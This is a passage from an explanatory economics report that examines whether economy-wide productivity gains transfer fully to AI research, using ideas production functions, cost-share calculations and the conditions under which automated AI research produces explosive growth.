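# Shoulders-of-giants spillovers: do economy-wide productivity gains carry over fully to AI research?

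## What is a shoulders-of-giants spillover, and what does "one-for-one" mean?

In growth economics, a shoulders-of-giants spillover is the help that existing knowledge gives to people looking for new knowledge. The name comes from Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. For example, a chemist starts from the periodic table, and a programmer starts from languages and libraries that other people wrote. Economists call this a spillover because it benefits people who never paid for it.

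Economists also summarise a country's technology in one number, its general productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given labour and capital. They usually measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. In some growth models, when general productivity rises by one per cent, research also becomes one per cent more productive. This assumption matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because better AI may raise productivity across the economy, and a more productive economy may then produce better AI sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the productivity gain carries over to research. Carrying over "one-for-one" can mean at least three things.

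### The ideas production function

Knowledge can spill over because using it does not use it up. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but it can use the same design. Patents only partly limit spillovers. Romer noted that the inventor of a widget can stop others from selling widgets, but cannot stop them from reading the patent and learning something that helps them design a "wodget".

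An ideas production function is an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from research inputs and existing knowledge. For an economy with a single stock of technology, a common form is:

new discoveries per year = theta × R^lambda × A^(1 − beta)

R is research effort, measured as either the number of researchers at work or research spending divided by the cost of a skilled worker. A is the level of technology already reached. In a model of the whole economy, A is also general productivity, and using A for both becomes a problem once AI research is modeled as a separate field. Theta is a constant that converts effort into discoveries. A "discovery" here is an addition to A, so a year's discoveries divided by A give the growth rate of technology.

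The exponents are elasticities, meaning that each is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with other things held fixed. Lambda, which this report calls returns to parallel research, is the elasticity of discovery with respect to the research effort applied at one time. If lambda is 0.5, one per cent more researchers produce about half a per cent more discoveries this year, and twice as many researchers produce only about 1.41 times as many discoveries.

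The exponent on A carries the shoulders-of-giants effect. Economists often write it as 1 − beta because they care mostly about growth rates, and dividing both sides of the equation by A gives:

growth rate of A = theta × R^lambda × A^(−beta)

Beta measures diminishing returns to ideas, meaning how strongly progress in a field makes further proportional progress in that field harder. If beta is zero, a fixed team of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If beta is one, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If beta is above one, the absolute amount also falls over time.

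Growth economists have nicknames for three effects behind these exponents. "Standing on shoulders" means that earlier ideas help researchers find new ones, which raises the exponent on A. "Fishing out" lowers that exponent because researchers find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones are harder to find. "Stepping on toes" means that researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories race for one patent or ten teams run much the same experiment in the same year. The extra teams add less than the early ones did, which keeps lambda below one.

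Duplication depends on how many people work at the same time. The help from earlier ideas and the depletion of easy ones both depend on how far the field has come, so studying a single field reveals only their net effect. Suppose earlier ideas add 0.8 to the exponent in one field and depletion subtracts 0.3, while in another field they add 2 and depletion subtracts 1.5. Both fields have a net exponent of 0.5, and with equal research effort they would have identical histories.

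They would respond differently to help from outside, though. A new microscope gives biologists a better tool without using up any of the easy discoveries in biology. So a field may gain a lot from progress elsewhere even if the net exponent within it is low.

### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

Romer set both exponents to one, so in his equation discovery is proportional to both the human capital in research (roughly, the researchers' years of education and training) and the stock of existing designs. He compared an engineer working today with an equally educated one working 100 years earlier. The modern engineer gets more done because they can draw on a century of solved design problems.

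He acknowledged that he chose proportionality largely for analytical convenience, and wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge helped research less than proportionally, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing as technology advanced, and growth would slow. Whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question, but he saw no evidence of it in recent history, so he kept the assumption of proportionality.

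Jones (2019) showed in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's contributions, that under this assumption, where constant research effort yields constant percentage gains, an economy grows steadily even if knowledge must be divided among users like any machine. Growth then does not require nonrivalry, Romer's central insight.

Charles Jones's main objection was empirical, and he had made it much earlier, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Romer's equation implies that more researchers permanently raise the growth rate, which economists call the scale effect. But research in the industrial countries had expanded enormously and growth had not sped up. US income per person has grown at a fairly steady 2 per cent a year for about 150 years. Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, note that the share of inventors in the American workforce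 more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. Taken literally, Romer's equation implies that quadrupling the number of researchers would quadruple the growth rate, from 2 per cent a year to 8.

Jones kept most of Romer's model and let the exponent on existing knowledge fall below one, which is the same as letting beta rise above zero. Steady growth then needs a growing research effort, and in the long run:

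growth rate of A = lambda × growth rate of R ÷ beta

With lambda at 1 and beta at 0.5, research effort that grows by 1 per cent a year sustains technology growth of 2 per cent a year. A fixed research force is enough for steady growth in Romer's version, but in Jones's version growth fades unless the research force keeps expanding, which ultimately ties growth to population. Economists call models of Jones's type semi-endogenous.

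The evidence counts heavily against Romer's exact equation, and Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb later added measurements of falling research productivity in many industries. It is less clear what should replace the equation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their theory review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that such data identify only the ratio of lambda to beta, not whether both are high or both are low. The usual reading is that beta is above zero, but some theorists go to the extreme of keeping beta at zero and supposing that extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. That would also explain why the growth rate stayed flat while the research force grew. Goldschlag and Ozimek describe another challenge to the usual reading, a study of more than four decades of firm data in which companies got, if anything,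 more ideas per research dollar, and something else held growth down.

### Growth at exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.1

Small differences in the exponent on existing knowledge change the character of growth, as a calculation made for this reference shows. The calculation assumes constant research effort and a technology level that starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Exponent on existing knowledge | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 400 years |
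|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | level 4, growing 1.0% a year | level 9, growing 0.7% a year | level 25, growing 0.4% a year |
| 1 | level 7.4, growing 2% a year | level 55, growing 2% a year | level 2,981, growing 2% a year |
| 1.1 | level 9.3, growing 2.5% a year | level 165, growing 3.3% a year | level 9.8 million, growing 10% a year |

If the exponent is 0.5, technology takes 41 years to double the first time, 59 years the second time and 83 years the third. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If the exponent is exactly 1, every doubling takes 35 years. This is exponential growth, like that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate.

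At 1.1 the first doubling takes about 33 years, and each later one takes roughly 7 per cent less time than the one before. Because the times shrink in this way, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, here 500 years. Economists call this explosive or hyperbolic growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising so that technology in the model reaches infinity in finite time.

People often call any very fast growth "exponential", so the two patterns are easy to confuse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones also distinguish two kinds of accelerating growth. In a Type I explosion, growth rates increase without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date. An exponent above one with constant research effort produces a Type II explosion. Their chapter gives the time until that date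 as one divided by the product of the starting growth rate and the amount by which the exponent exceeds one. With values of 0.02 and 0.1, this is the 500 years above.

The starting growth rate matters as much as the exponent. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 69 per cent a year. At that rate, and with the same exponent of 1.1, the formula gives a date about 14 years away instead of 500. This is also an illustration calculated for this reference. It assumes research effort stays at its current level, and the exponent of 1.1 is arbitrary, not an estimate for AI.

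No physical quantity reaches infinity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Jones's equation to AI. They stress that elasticities need not stay constant, so a field may accelerate for a while and then run into a bottleneck, though they consider even such a temporary acceleration notable. The economies with exponents of 1 and 1.1 are also hard to tell apart in practice. After a century their growth rates differ by only half a percentage point, which wars, recessions and changes in statistical method could easily hide.

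### Three meanings of "one-for-one"

All of this concerned a single stock of technology. AI research needs two. Let A stand for general productivity, and let S stand for AI software, the level of AI algorithms, measured by how much can be done with a given amount of computing. An ideas production function for AI is then:

new AI discoveries per year = theta × R^lambda × S^(1 − beta) × A^phi

R, lambda and beta now describe AI research. The new exponent, phi, is the cross-sector spillover, defined as the elasticity of AI discovery with respect to general productivity, with research inputs and AI software held fixed. If phi is one, a one per cent rise in general productivity raises the rate of AI discovery by one per cent, which is full transfer. Transfer is partial if phi is between zero and one, and absent if phi is zero.

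"One-for-one" may describe a field's effect on itself. One per cent more AI software would then raise AI discovery by one per cent, so beta is zero. This is Romer's linear assumption applied to AI, and Jones's evidence is about this kind of assumption. The assumption does not determine phi, because a field's discoveries could rise in exact proportion to its own past results while gaining nothing from better logistics or cheaper steel.

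The phrase may also mean that phi equals one. Here the gains start outside AI research, in electricity supply, manufacturing or office work, and AI researchers find more as a result, without extra researchers or computers. This claim is at issue when a growth model lets general productivity carry over fully to AI research.

A third relationship sounds similar but gives a different number. Suppose general productivity makes AI researchers more effective to the same degree as it does accountants and welders. A one per cent rise in productivity then has the same effect as one per cent more researchers. Research effort in the equation becomes A × R, and the exponent lambda applies to the whole product, so discovery rises by lambda per cent. If lambda is 0.5, the same one per cent gain for every worker raises AI discovery by half a per cent. Phi therefore equals lambda, and the transfer is partial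 unless lambda is one.

Suppose lambda is 0.5 and general productivity doubles, while AI software, the number of AI researchers and their computers stay the same. If the only proportional link is from AI software to AI discovery, the rate of discovery does not change. If phi is one, the rate doubles. If researchers become twice as effective, as other workers do, the rate rises by 41 per cent.

That last figure rests on treating a doubling of one researcher's productivity as equivalent to hiring a second researcher, which suits some gains better than others. If a better tool lets one person finish the same chain of experiments in half the time, no second person duplicates the work, and discovery might rise by more than lambda implies. Trammell and Korinek similarly suggest that lambda may be higher for automated research than it has been for human research, because people are separate brains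 that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing can go into one larger and better connected system.

Higher productivity can also speed up research by giving a country more output to spend on it. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which machines do the research and the stock of machines grows in proportion to output. Output is proportional to A, so research effort is too. This adds lambda to the exponent, so the growth rate of technology depends on A^(lambda − beta) instead of A^(−beta). The same lambda appeared when every worker became more effective, but here it appears because the economy buys more research. Phi excludes this effect because it is defined with research inputs held fixed. If a model includes both effects, a one per cent rise in general productivity raises AI discovery by phi plus lambda per cent, and a modeller who has already included the extra spending in phi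 will count it twice.

Romer ruled out the spending route by assumption. In his model, research uses only human capital and knowledge, with no machines or ordinary labour, and the total supply of human capital is fixed. He called these assumptions extreme and made them to keep the algebra manageable. They fit AI research poorly because its inputs, as Cunningham and colleagues list them, include computing for experiments and for running AI models, and a richer economy can buy more of both.

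### Why a one-sector model cannot separate them

In Romer's model, all three relationships hold at once. The economy has one A, the stock of designs from every industry, so the model doesn't distinguish a researcher's own field from other fields. Skilled workers in manufacturing also become more productive in proportion to A, so a general gain helps them and the researchers equally. And because Romer set lambda to one, discovery rises in proportion to each researcher's effectiveness. The model therefore can't show how much each relationship contributes to growth, but that separation isn't needed for questions about the economy as a whole.

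Applying the exponent from such a model to AI is a problem because the exponent combines two effects. Suppose that AI software and general productivity were a single stock, so that S equals A. The two exponents in the AI equation would merge into one, 1 − beta + phi, and fitting the equation to past growth would reveal only their sum. If the sum is 0.5, the field's own knowledge could contribute 0.5 and outside productivity nothing. Or the field's own knowledge could contribute −0.5, because easy ideas run out fast, and outside productivity a full 1. Both cases produce the same single-sector history. But if the stocks are separate and general productivity doubles while AI software stays fixed, AI discovery does not change in the first case and doubles in the second.

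Data from a single industry are of limited use because the researcher has to assume how much progress in other industries contributed. Trammell and Korinek give a ratio of lambda to beta of about 5 for semiconductors, but note that this holds only if the industry has had no spillovers from other industries. The figure comes from chip efficiency doubling roughly every 18 months while the research workforce behind it grew about one fifth as fast. If progress elsewhere contributed to the efficiency gains, the industry's own researchers account for less of them, and the true ratio is lower.

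How much lower? Steady growth in a field requires that:

beta × growth of the field = lambda × growth of research effort + phi × growth of general productivity

A doubling every 18 months is growth of about 46 per cent a year, and a fifth of that is about 9 per cent. If lambda is one and general productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, beta is 0.20 and the ratio is 5 with no transfer, while beta is 0.22 and the ratio is 4.5 with full transfer. The correction is small because general progress adds only 1 per cent a year to the 9 per cent growth in research effort. In a fast-moving field, estimates of beta therefore depend little on phi, but phi itself is hard to estimate because the record looks nearly the same whether phi is zero or one. The outside help may have come mainly from neighbouring fields that advance much faster than the economy as a whole, in which case the correction would be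 larger.

Modellers can avoid the merger by giving each field its own stock of technology and each link between fields its own exponent, as Davidson and colleagues (2026) do in a network model of innovation. Modellers still have to estimate or assume those exponents.

Papers in this literature use the same symbols for different things. Cunningham and colleagues use A for algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Their A is close to what S means here, and their elasticity of new discoveries to A measures the effect of AI algorithms on further AI algorithms. Aghion and colleagues use S for research labour and beta for the share of tasks that machines have taken over. Phi is the symbol most likely to mislead. In their chapter, as in many growth papers, phi is the exponent on a field's own stock of knowledge, which this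 report writes as 1 − beta. A growth economist who finds evidence against a phi of one is saying that Jones was right about Romer's linear equation. That finding isn't evidence about how much of a productivity gain in the rest of the economy reaches AI research.

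## How could productivity gains elsewhere reach AI research?

Productivity gains in the rest of the economy can help AI researchers in three ways. Researchers may pick up useful knowledge without paying for it, suppliers may sell them better or cheaper equipment, and a richer economy may give them more money to spend. Only the free knowledge counts toward phi, because phi is defined with research inputs held fixed. AI research can still get much of the benefit of a productivity gain through purchases, depending mostly on how research budgets are split between people and machines.

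### Knowledge without payment

AI developers train almost all modern systems by gradient descent. A program measures how wrong the system's answers are, works out which way to adjust each of the system's internal numbers to shrink the error, moves each one slightly, and repeats. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published the basic method in 1847 for use in astronomical calculations. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, working in statistics, showed that a related step-by-step method succeeds even when every step relies on a noisy measurement. Their result helps explain why a system can learn from a small sample of its data at a time, and AI companies use it for free, as they do Cauchy's method.

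Both results are cross-sector spillovers in the strict sense, but they are only loosely connected to general productivity. Cauchy's method had no noticeable effect on French output in 1847, and a warehouse that ships parcels faster raises measured productivity without giving AI researchers any new knowledge. For phi to be large, knowledge useful to AI researchers has to grow roughly in step with measured productivity.

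Data are a borderline case. People filled the Internet with text for their own reasons, and AI developers later found ways to train systems on it. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further large advances may require a continuous record of what people learn in the course of their work. Data would then limit AI research however many automated researchers a company could run, and the supply of data would grow with the economy's output. This effect is separate from phi if the equation lists data as a research input, but part of phi if the equation includes only researchers and computers.

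### Chips, power and instruments

AI companies pay for most of what they get from other industries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what developers spent on hardware and energy for the final training runs of the largest models. On average, 44 per cent went on specialised AI chips, 29 per cent on the rest of the servers, 17 per cent on the network linking the servers, and 9 per cent on energy. To calculate how fast the hardware loses value, the paper uses an estimate that machine-learning chips deliver about 38 per cent more performance per dollar each year. A laboratory with a fixed hardware budget therefore gets more computing every year without having to learn how to make chips.

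Sometimes AI researchers can benefit from another industry's progress by buying its products, but only once they discover how to use them. Chip makers developed graphics processors largely for video games, and Trammell and Korinek credit Raina and colleagues with discovering in 2009 that these processors could do much more of AI's computation in parallel.

Cheaper electricity would reduce costs less. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the total cost of developing four well-known models, so a 10 per cent fall in its price would save 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. They add that regulation and logistics may make it hard to secure enough power. A company that has chips waiting for a grid connection would gain far more from faster power-station construction than one would expect from its electricity bill.

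The same mechanism operates outside computing, through scientific instruments. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a study of the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense X-rays for examining materials. After it opened, scientists based nearby published more relative to scientists elsewhere in the country. Access to better equipment raised their output, even if they received no new theory.

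Whether better equipment looks like a spillover depends on how economists measure research effort. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on staff and half on chips, and chips become 20 per cent cheaper while salaries stay the same. It can now buy 25 per cent more computing. If staff and computing count equally and lambda is one, discovery rises by about 12 per cent. But an economist who measures effort as spending divided by the cost of a skilled worker would record no change and credit the whole 12 per cent to outside knowledge. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues subtract the growth in the prices of research inputs from the growth in research spending. They note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because computing prices fall rapidly and wages do not.

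### Lab equipment models

In some growth models, general productivity gains reach research only through the inputs it buys. In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) asked whether two similar developed economies would grow faster in the long run if they opened up to each other, and answered for two kinds of research. In their "knowledge-driven" version, research uses only skilled people and the existing stock of designs, as in Romer's own model. In their "lab equipment" version, research uses skilled labour, ordinary labour and capital goods in the same proportions as manufacturing does, and existing designs do not help researchers directly.

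Because the recipe for research is then the same as the recipe for goods, paying for research amounts to buying ordinary output:

new discoveries per year = theta × research spending, measured in units of output

This equation has no separate term for knowledge, but general productivity still affects research because it determines how much a given amount of labour and capital can produce. If an economy devotes 3 per cent of its workers and machines to research and its general productivity rises by 1 per cent, those workers and machines produce 1 per cent more research, just as the others produce 1 per cent more cars and furniture. The gain carries over fully to research even though no researcher has learned anything from another field.

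If two countries trade goods but not ideas, their long-run growth rate stays the same in the knowledge-driven version, because researchers have no use for foreign machines. In the lab equipment version it rises, because laboratories can buy specialised equipment from both countries. Someone using a foreign microscope benefits from foreign optics without understanding lens design. Likewise, an AI company benefits from decades of work on chip manufacturing whenever it buys a chip.

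Even if research inherits the economy's productivity gains, growth may not speed up. Many later models simplify further by treating capital as the only research input, which Trammell and Korinek call unrealistic. Those models avoid runaway growth because an inventor profits only until a rival improves on the invention. When innovations arrive faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, so firms have less reason to invest in the next and may not do much more research even if it becomes cheaper.

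The bigger difficulty for AI is the assumption that research uses inputs in the same proportions as the rest of the economy. Laboratories employ people whose work differs from factory work, and a productivity gain in factories makes those people more expensive to employ without automatically making them better at research.

### Why a larger budget may not hire more researchers

When productivity rises across an economy, pay tends to rise in every occupation, including those where productivity has not changed. A barber in a rich country cuts hair about as fast as one in a poor country but earns much more, because the barbershop has to compete with other employers for staff. Research laboratories also have to compete for staff, so the pay they offer tends to rise too.

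Suppose a country spends its entire $10 billion annual research budget on salaries, employing 100,000 researchers at $100,000 each. Productivity then rises enough to increase output and pay by 10 per cent, and the country keeps spending the same share of its output on research. The budget grows to $11 billion, but the average salary grows to $110,000, so the country still employs 100,000 researchers, an effect called the wage offset. A productivity gain increases output but not the number of people, so a country that wants more researchers has to take them from other work.

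Research that uses only labour therefore benefits from general productivity gains only if knowledge spills over, either as ideas or as methods that make researchers more effective.

The offset depends on pay keeping up with output, which it does while workers receive a roughly constant share of national income. Trammell and Korinek say this share has been roughly constant over the long run, but that full automation would end this pattern and wages might then rise or fall. If pay fell behind output, a given share of output could pay for more researchers, though the country would still have to find them.

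A single field can escape the offset for a while by drawing people and money from other fields, and AI has done so on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025. According to Cottier and colleagues, the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs multiplied by 2.4 a year from 2016. At that rate, costs rise more than 400-fold in seven years, while a world economy growing at about 3 per cent a year expands by roughly a quarter. General economic growth therefore explains almost none of the increase, which happened because investors moved money into AI in expectation of a return. This makes past AI budgets a poor guide to the effect of a 1 per cent rise in general productivity.

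Economic growth can increase capital much more easily than the number of people, and Besiroglu and colleagues build their argument on this difference. In their model, the workforce grows independently of the economy, but investment comes out of output, so faster growth brings more machines. More machines per scientist produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output again. They calculate that if deep learning spread through American research and made all of it as dependent on computing as computer vision is, productivity growth would rise from its average of 1.2 per cent a year since 1948 to between 2.1 and 2.4 per cent. For that to happen, the other sciences would have to come to resemble computer vision, which has unusually plentiful good data. The researchers think companies would invest in collecting data wherever it was profitable.

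### How much can purchases deliver?

The calculation below, made for this reference, estimates how much AI discovery would eventually rise after a 1 per cent increase in general productivity if phi were zero, so that the gain reached AI research only through purchases.

Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income and the owners of capital receive 40 per cent. In the usual growth equation, 1 per cent more capital then raises output by 0.4 per cent. When general productivity rises by 1 per cent, output at first rises by 1 per cent. If people save a constant share of their income, the extra output pays for more capital. Once the capital stock has grown by 1 per cent, it adds another 0.4 per cent to output. That pays for more capital, which adds 0.16 per cent, and so on. The series 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … adds up to 1 ÷ 0.6, so capital and output both end up about 1.67 per cent higher.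 Trammell and Korinek derive the same relationship in general form.

Now suppose AI research keeps its share of output, so its budget also grows by 1.67 per cent. Pay has risen by 1.67 per cent as well, which means that the budget hires the same number of researchers as before. It does buy 1.67 per cent more computing and other capital, provided that their price relative to other goods has not changed. How much this helps depends on the importance of capital in research, which the calculation takes to be capital's share of research cost. The result is:

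percentage rise in AI discovery = lambda × capital's share of research cost ÷ labour's share of national income

With lambda at one, a capital share of 10 per cent gives 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17 per cent. A capital share of two thirds gives about 1.1 per cent, slightly more than full transfer. The break-even capital share is 60 per cent, because the extra equipment then exactly offsets the fact that the larger budget pays for no additional staff.

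| What the cost share describes | Capital's share of research cost | Eventual rise in discovery from 1% higher productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US university research in science and engineering, 2020 | about 6% | 0.10% |
| Research across the whole economy | about 10% | 0.17% |
| Computer vision, best division implied by Besiroglu and colleagues | 29–44% | 0.48–0.73% |
| Four large models, range from Cottier and colleagues | 51–71% | 0.85–1.18% |
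| Illustration with salaries at one third of cost | about 67% | 1.1% |
| Research with no human labour | 100% | 1.67% |

The differences between these cost shares matter more than anything else in the calculation, and the figures come from quite different kinds of evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues' 6 per cent comes from a government survey of universities and covers science and engineering as a whole. In individual fields they found shares between 3 and 20 per cent, with chemistry at 14 per cent and physics at 15. Davidson and colleagues, who built the network model of innovation, attribute the economy-wide 10 per cent to Besiroglu and colleagues. University accounts may be a poor guide to company laboratories, although Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of Belgian firms that also put the share below 15 per cent.

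For computer vision, they inferred computing's share of the budget from model performance. They collected 151 deep learning models for image classification and object detection, published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated how far each improved on its contemporaries' baseline, how much computing it used, and how experienced its research team was. From these estimates they worked out how strongly progress depended on computing and on people, and hence how a cost-conscious laboratory would divide its budget. It would spend 29 to 44 per cent on computing, which is several times the share in most university fields but below the 60 per cent at which purchases alone would give full transfer.

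Cottier and colleagues instead counted the costs of developing GPT-3 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, OPT-175B from Meta and Gemini Ultra from Google, including experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. When they included company shares given as pay, staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for the remaining few per cent. The table treats everything except staff as capital. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the estimate as roughly one third of training cost going on researchers' salaries, which leaves the two thirds used in the illustration.

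Training cost is only part of total research cost. Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time the people listed on each paper had spent on the model, and they left out operations staff, data purchases and much of the data centre itself. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which implies a multiple of ten. That would raise capital's share. But a company that runs so many other experiments also pays people to design them, so capital's share of the cost of all AI research could be above or below two thirds.

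Lambda matters as much as the cost share, and setting it to one is generous. Besiroglu and colleagues' main estimates, which combine both vision tasks, imply that 1 per cent more computing raises the rate of progress by only 0.15 to 0.18 per cent. One per cent more of every input, including people, raises it by 0.42 to 0.47 per cent, which corresponds to a lambda a little below one half. Using the computing estimates directly in the calculation gives a rise in discovery of 0.24 to 0.29 per cent, about a quarter of full transfer. Those estimates compare teams working at around the same time, so they measure the advantage of having more computing than rivals. The effect of every team having more could be smaller if teams duplicated each other's experiments, or larger if the results spread.

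The result also depends heavily on the assumption about prices. The example treats the productivity gain as equally large in every industry, including chip manufacturing. If every industry except chip manufacturing became 1 per cent more productive, chips would become about 1 per cent more expensive relative to other goods, and the larger research budget would buy only about 0.67 per cent more computing. With capital at two thirds of cost and lambda at one, discovery would rise by 0.44 per cent instead of 1.1. If chip makers improve faster than everyone else, as they have for decades, AI researchers gain more than the example suggests. That additional gain comes from progress in one supplying industry, so a model that includes only general productivity will leave it out.

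The 1.67 per cent is a long-run figure. At first the purchase route delivers almost nothing, because the number of machines has not yet grown and the cost of using them has risen along with wages. If capital loses 5 per cent of its value each year and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, half of the adjustment takes about 16 years. AI companies might adjust faster because they replace their computers every few years. The calculation also holds AI software fixed. It assumes constant cost shares too, which would be wrong if researchers and computers cannot easily substitute for each other.

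Even when phi is zero, a productivity gain can raise AI discovery roughly in proportion if capital makes up around two thirds of research cost and lambda is close to one. Observing that AI discovery rises one-for-one with general productivity is therefore not enough to establish that knowledge has spilled over. A researcher would also need to know what laboratories bought and at what prices, and then work out how much of the extra discovery those purchases don't explain. Whether the gain came through purchases or spillovers matters because a chip shortage or a fall in investment would cut off the purchases, while a published theorem would remain available to everyone.

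## How much does self-reinforcing growth depend on the size of the spillover?

Better AI software can raise general productivity, which can in turn improve AI software. This loop might add a little to growth or make it explosive, depending on the strength of every link, of which phi is only one.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, worked out when such loops become explosive. Their model divides research into sectors, such as AI software and computing hardware, and links them in an innovation network. Discovery in each sector depends on its research effort, its progress so far, and the technology of the other sectors. The sectors can also affect each other without a direct spillover, because AI can do part of the research in other fields, and higher output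 can pay for more research inputs, which raise output again (the economic feedback loop).

### Two sectors that help each other

The simplest network has two sectors, AI software and general research, with only direct spillovers between them:

growth rate of S = theta_S × R_S^lambda × S^(−beta_S) × A^phi

growth rate of A = theta_A × R_A^lambda × A^(−beta_A) × S^phi_SA

The first line is the earlier equation for AI discovery, divided by S. The second is its counterpart for general productivity, where phi_SA is the spillover from AI software to general research.

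Suppose AI software ends up 1 per cent better than it would otherwise have been. General researchers then make discoveries phi_SA per cent faster, and general productivity pulls ahead of its old path. As it does so, diminishing returns slow it down by beta_A per cent for every 1 per cent gained. The two effects cancel once general productivity is phi_SA ÷ beta_A per cent above the old path. By the same reasoning, each 1 per cent of extra general productivity eventually raises AI software by phi ÷ beta_S per cent. After one trip around the loop, the original 1 per cent has therefore produced a further gain in software of:

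strength of the loop = (phi × phi_SA) ÷ (beta_S × beta_A)

If the strength is 0.5, the first 1 per cent leads to another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. If the strength is above one, each round adds more than the last and the total has no limit. Growth explodes when the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the two betas, even if the number of researchers never changes. This rule assumes both betas are positive, since growth would explode in a sector with a negative beta even without spillovers.

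Two sectors can therefore grow explosively together even when neither could alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that if organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

The first worked example, calculated for this reference, sets lambda at 1, beta_S at 1 and beta_A at 3.1. The value of beta_S, for software, matches Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, in which algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The value of beta_A, for general research, comes from American productivity data. The example assumes that AI does none of the research and that spillovers are full in both directions.

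The product of the spillovers (1) is less than the product of the betas (3.1), so growth doesn't explode. The loop's strength is 1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32. Its successive rounds add up, so closing the loop multiplies long-run growth by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 1.48. In the table, phi varies, the spillover from software to general research stays full, and research effort grows by 1 per cent a year in both sectors.

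| Phi | Loop multiplies growth by | Long-run growth of AI software | Long-run growth of general productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00% a year | 0.65% a year |
| 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.18% a year | 0.70% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.38% a year | 0.77% a year |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.95% a year | 0.95% a year |

Software growth almost doubles between the first row and the last. The feedback loop accounts for a multiplier of 1.48, and the rest of the increase is the help that software would get from general research even if it contributed nothing to it. Halving phi cuts the multiplier to 1.19, which removes more than half of the loop's effect. Growth would become explosive only if phi exceeded 3.1, about three times full transfer.

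Even these modest effects assume a generous spillover from AI software to general research. If AI software triples every year and spills over fully, the growth rate of general productivity should at first nearly triple every year too, but productivity statistics show no such acceleration. If phi_SA is lowered to 0.1 and phi stays at 1, the loop multiplies growth by only 1.03.

The choice of lambda also matters, because growth data can be used mostly to estimate the ratio of lambda to beta. A modeller who lowers lambda to 0.5 must also halve both betas, to 0.5 and 1.55. Their product is then 0.78, and full spillovers in both directions would cause an explosion after all. But full transfer is a much stronger assumption when lambda is 0.5, because it means that doubling general productivity helps AI discovery as much as quadrupling the research staff. If spillovers instead work by making each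 researcher more effective, phi and phi_SA both equal lambda, so they also fall to 0.5 and the strength of the loop stays at 0.32.

### Loops through more than two sectors

When several loops overlap, multiplying the links around one of them is not enough to determine whether growth explodes. Davidson and colleagues' general rule, as Cunningham and colleagues set it out, uses the dominant eigenvalue, a number from matrix algebra, calculated from a table of elasticities. For each stock, such as AI software, chips or general technology, the table gives the percentage by which a 1 per cent increase in that stock changes the yearly additions to every stock, including itself.

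The next step is to find a mix of increases that the table scales up or down without changing its proportions. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. If it is above one, the yearly additions rise by a larger percentage than the stocks did, and growth is explosive.

The first worked example combines a 1 per cent increase in AI software with a 0.4 per cent increase in general productivity. Together, these raise yearly additions to software by 0.4 per cent and yearly additions to general productivity by 0.16 per cent. Both are 0.4 times the original increases, so the eigenvalue is 0.4 and growth fades unless research effort keeps growing.

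### When AI does most of the software research

Automation changes the result because better software then adds to the research effort that improves software. With 1 per cent better software, the same chips can do the work of 1 per cent more AI researchers. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks in software research, total research effort rises by 0.9 per cent. With lambda at 1, this offsets 0.9 of software's beta of 1, leaving 0.1.

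The second worked example, also a calculation made for this reference, starts from there. It keeps the number of people and the amount of hardware fixed, and assumes that the remaining human tasks do not become a bottleneck. Beta_A is still 3.1. Software now helps general research only by doing some of its tasks, so f_A, the automated share of general research, takes the place of phi_SA. The condition for an explosion becomes:

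phi × f_A > 0.1 × 3.1 = 0.31

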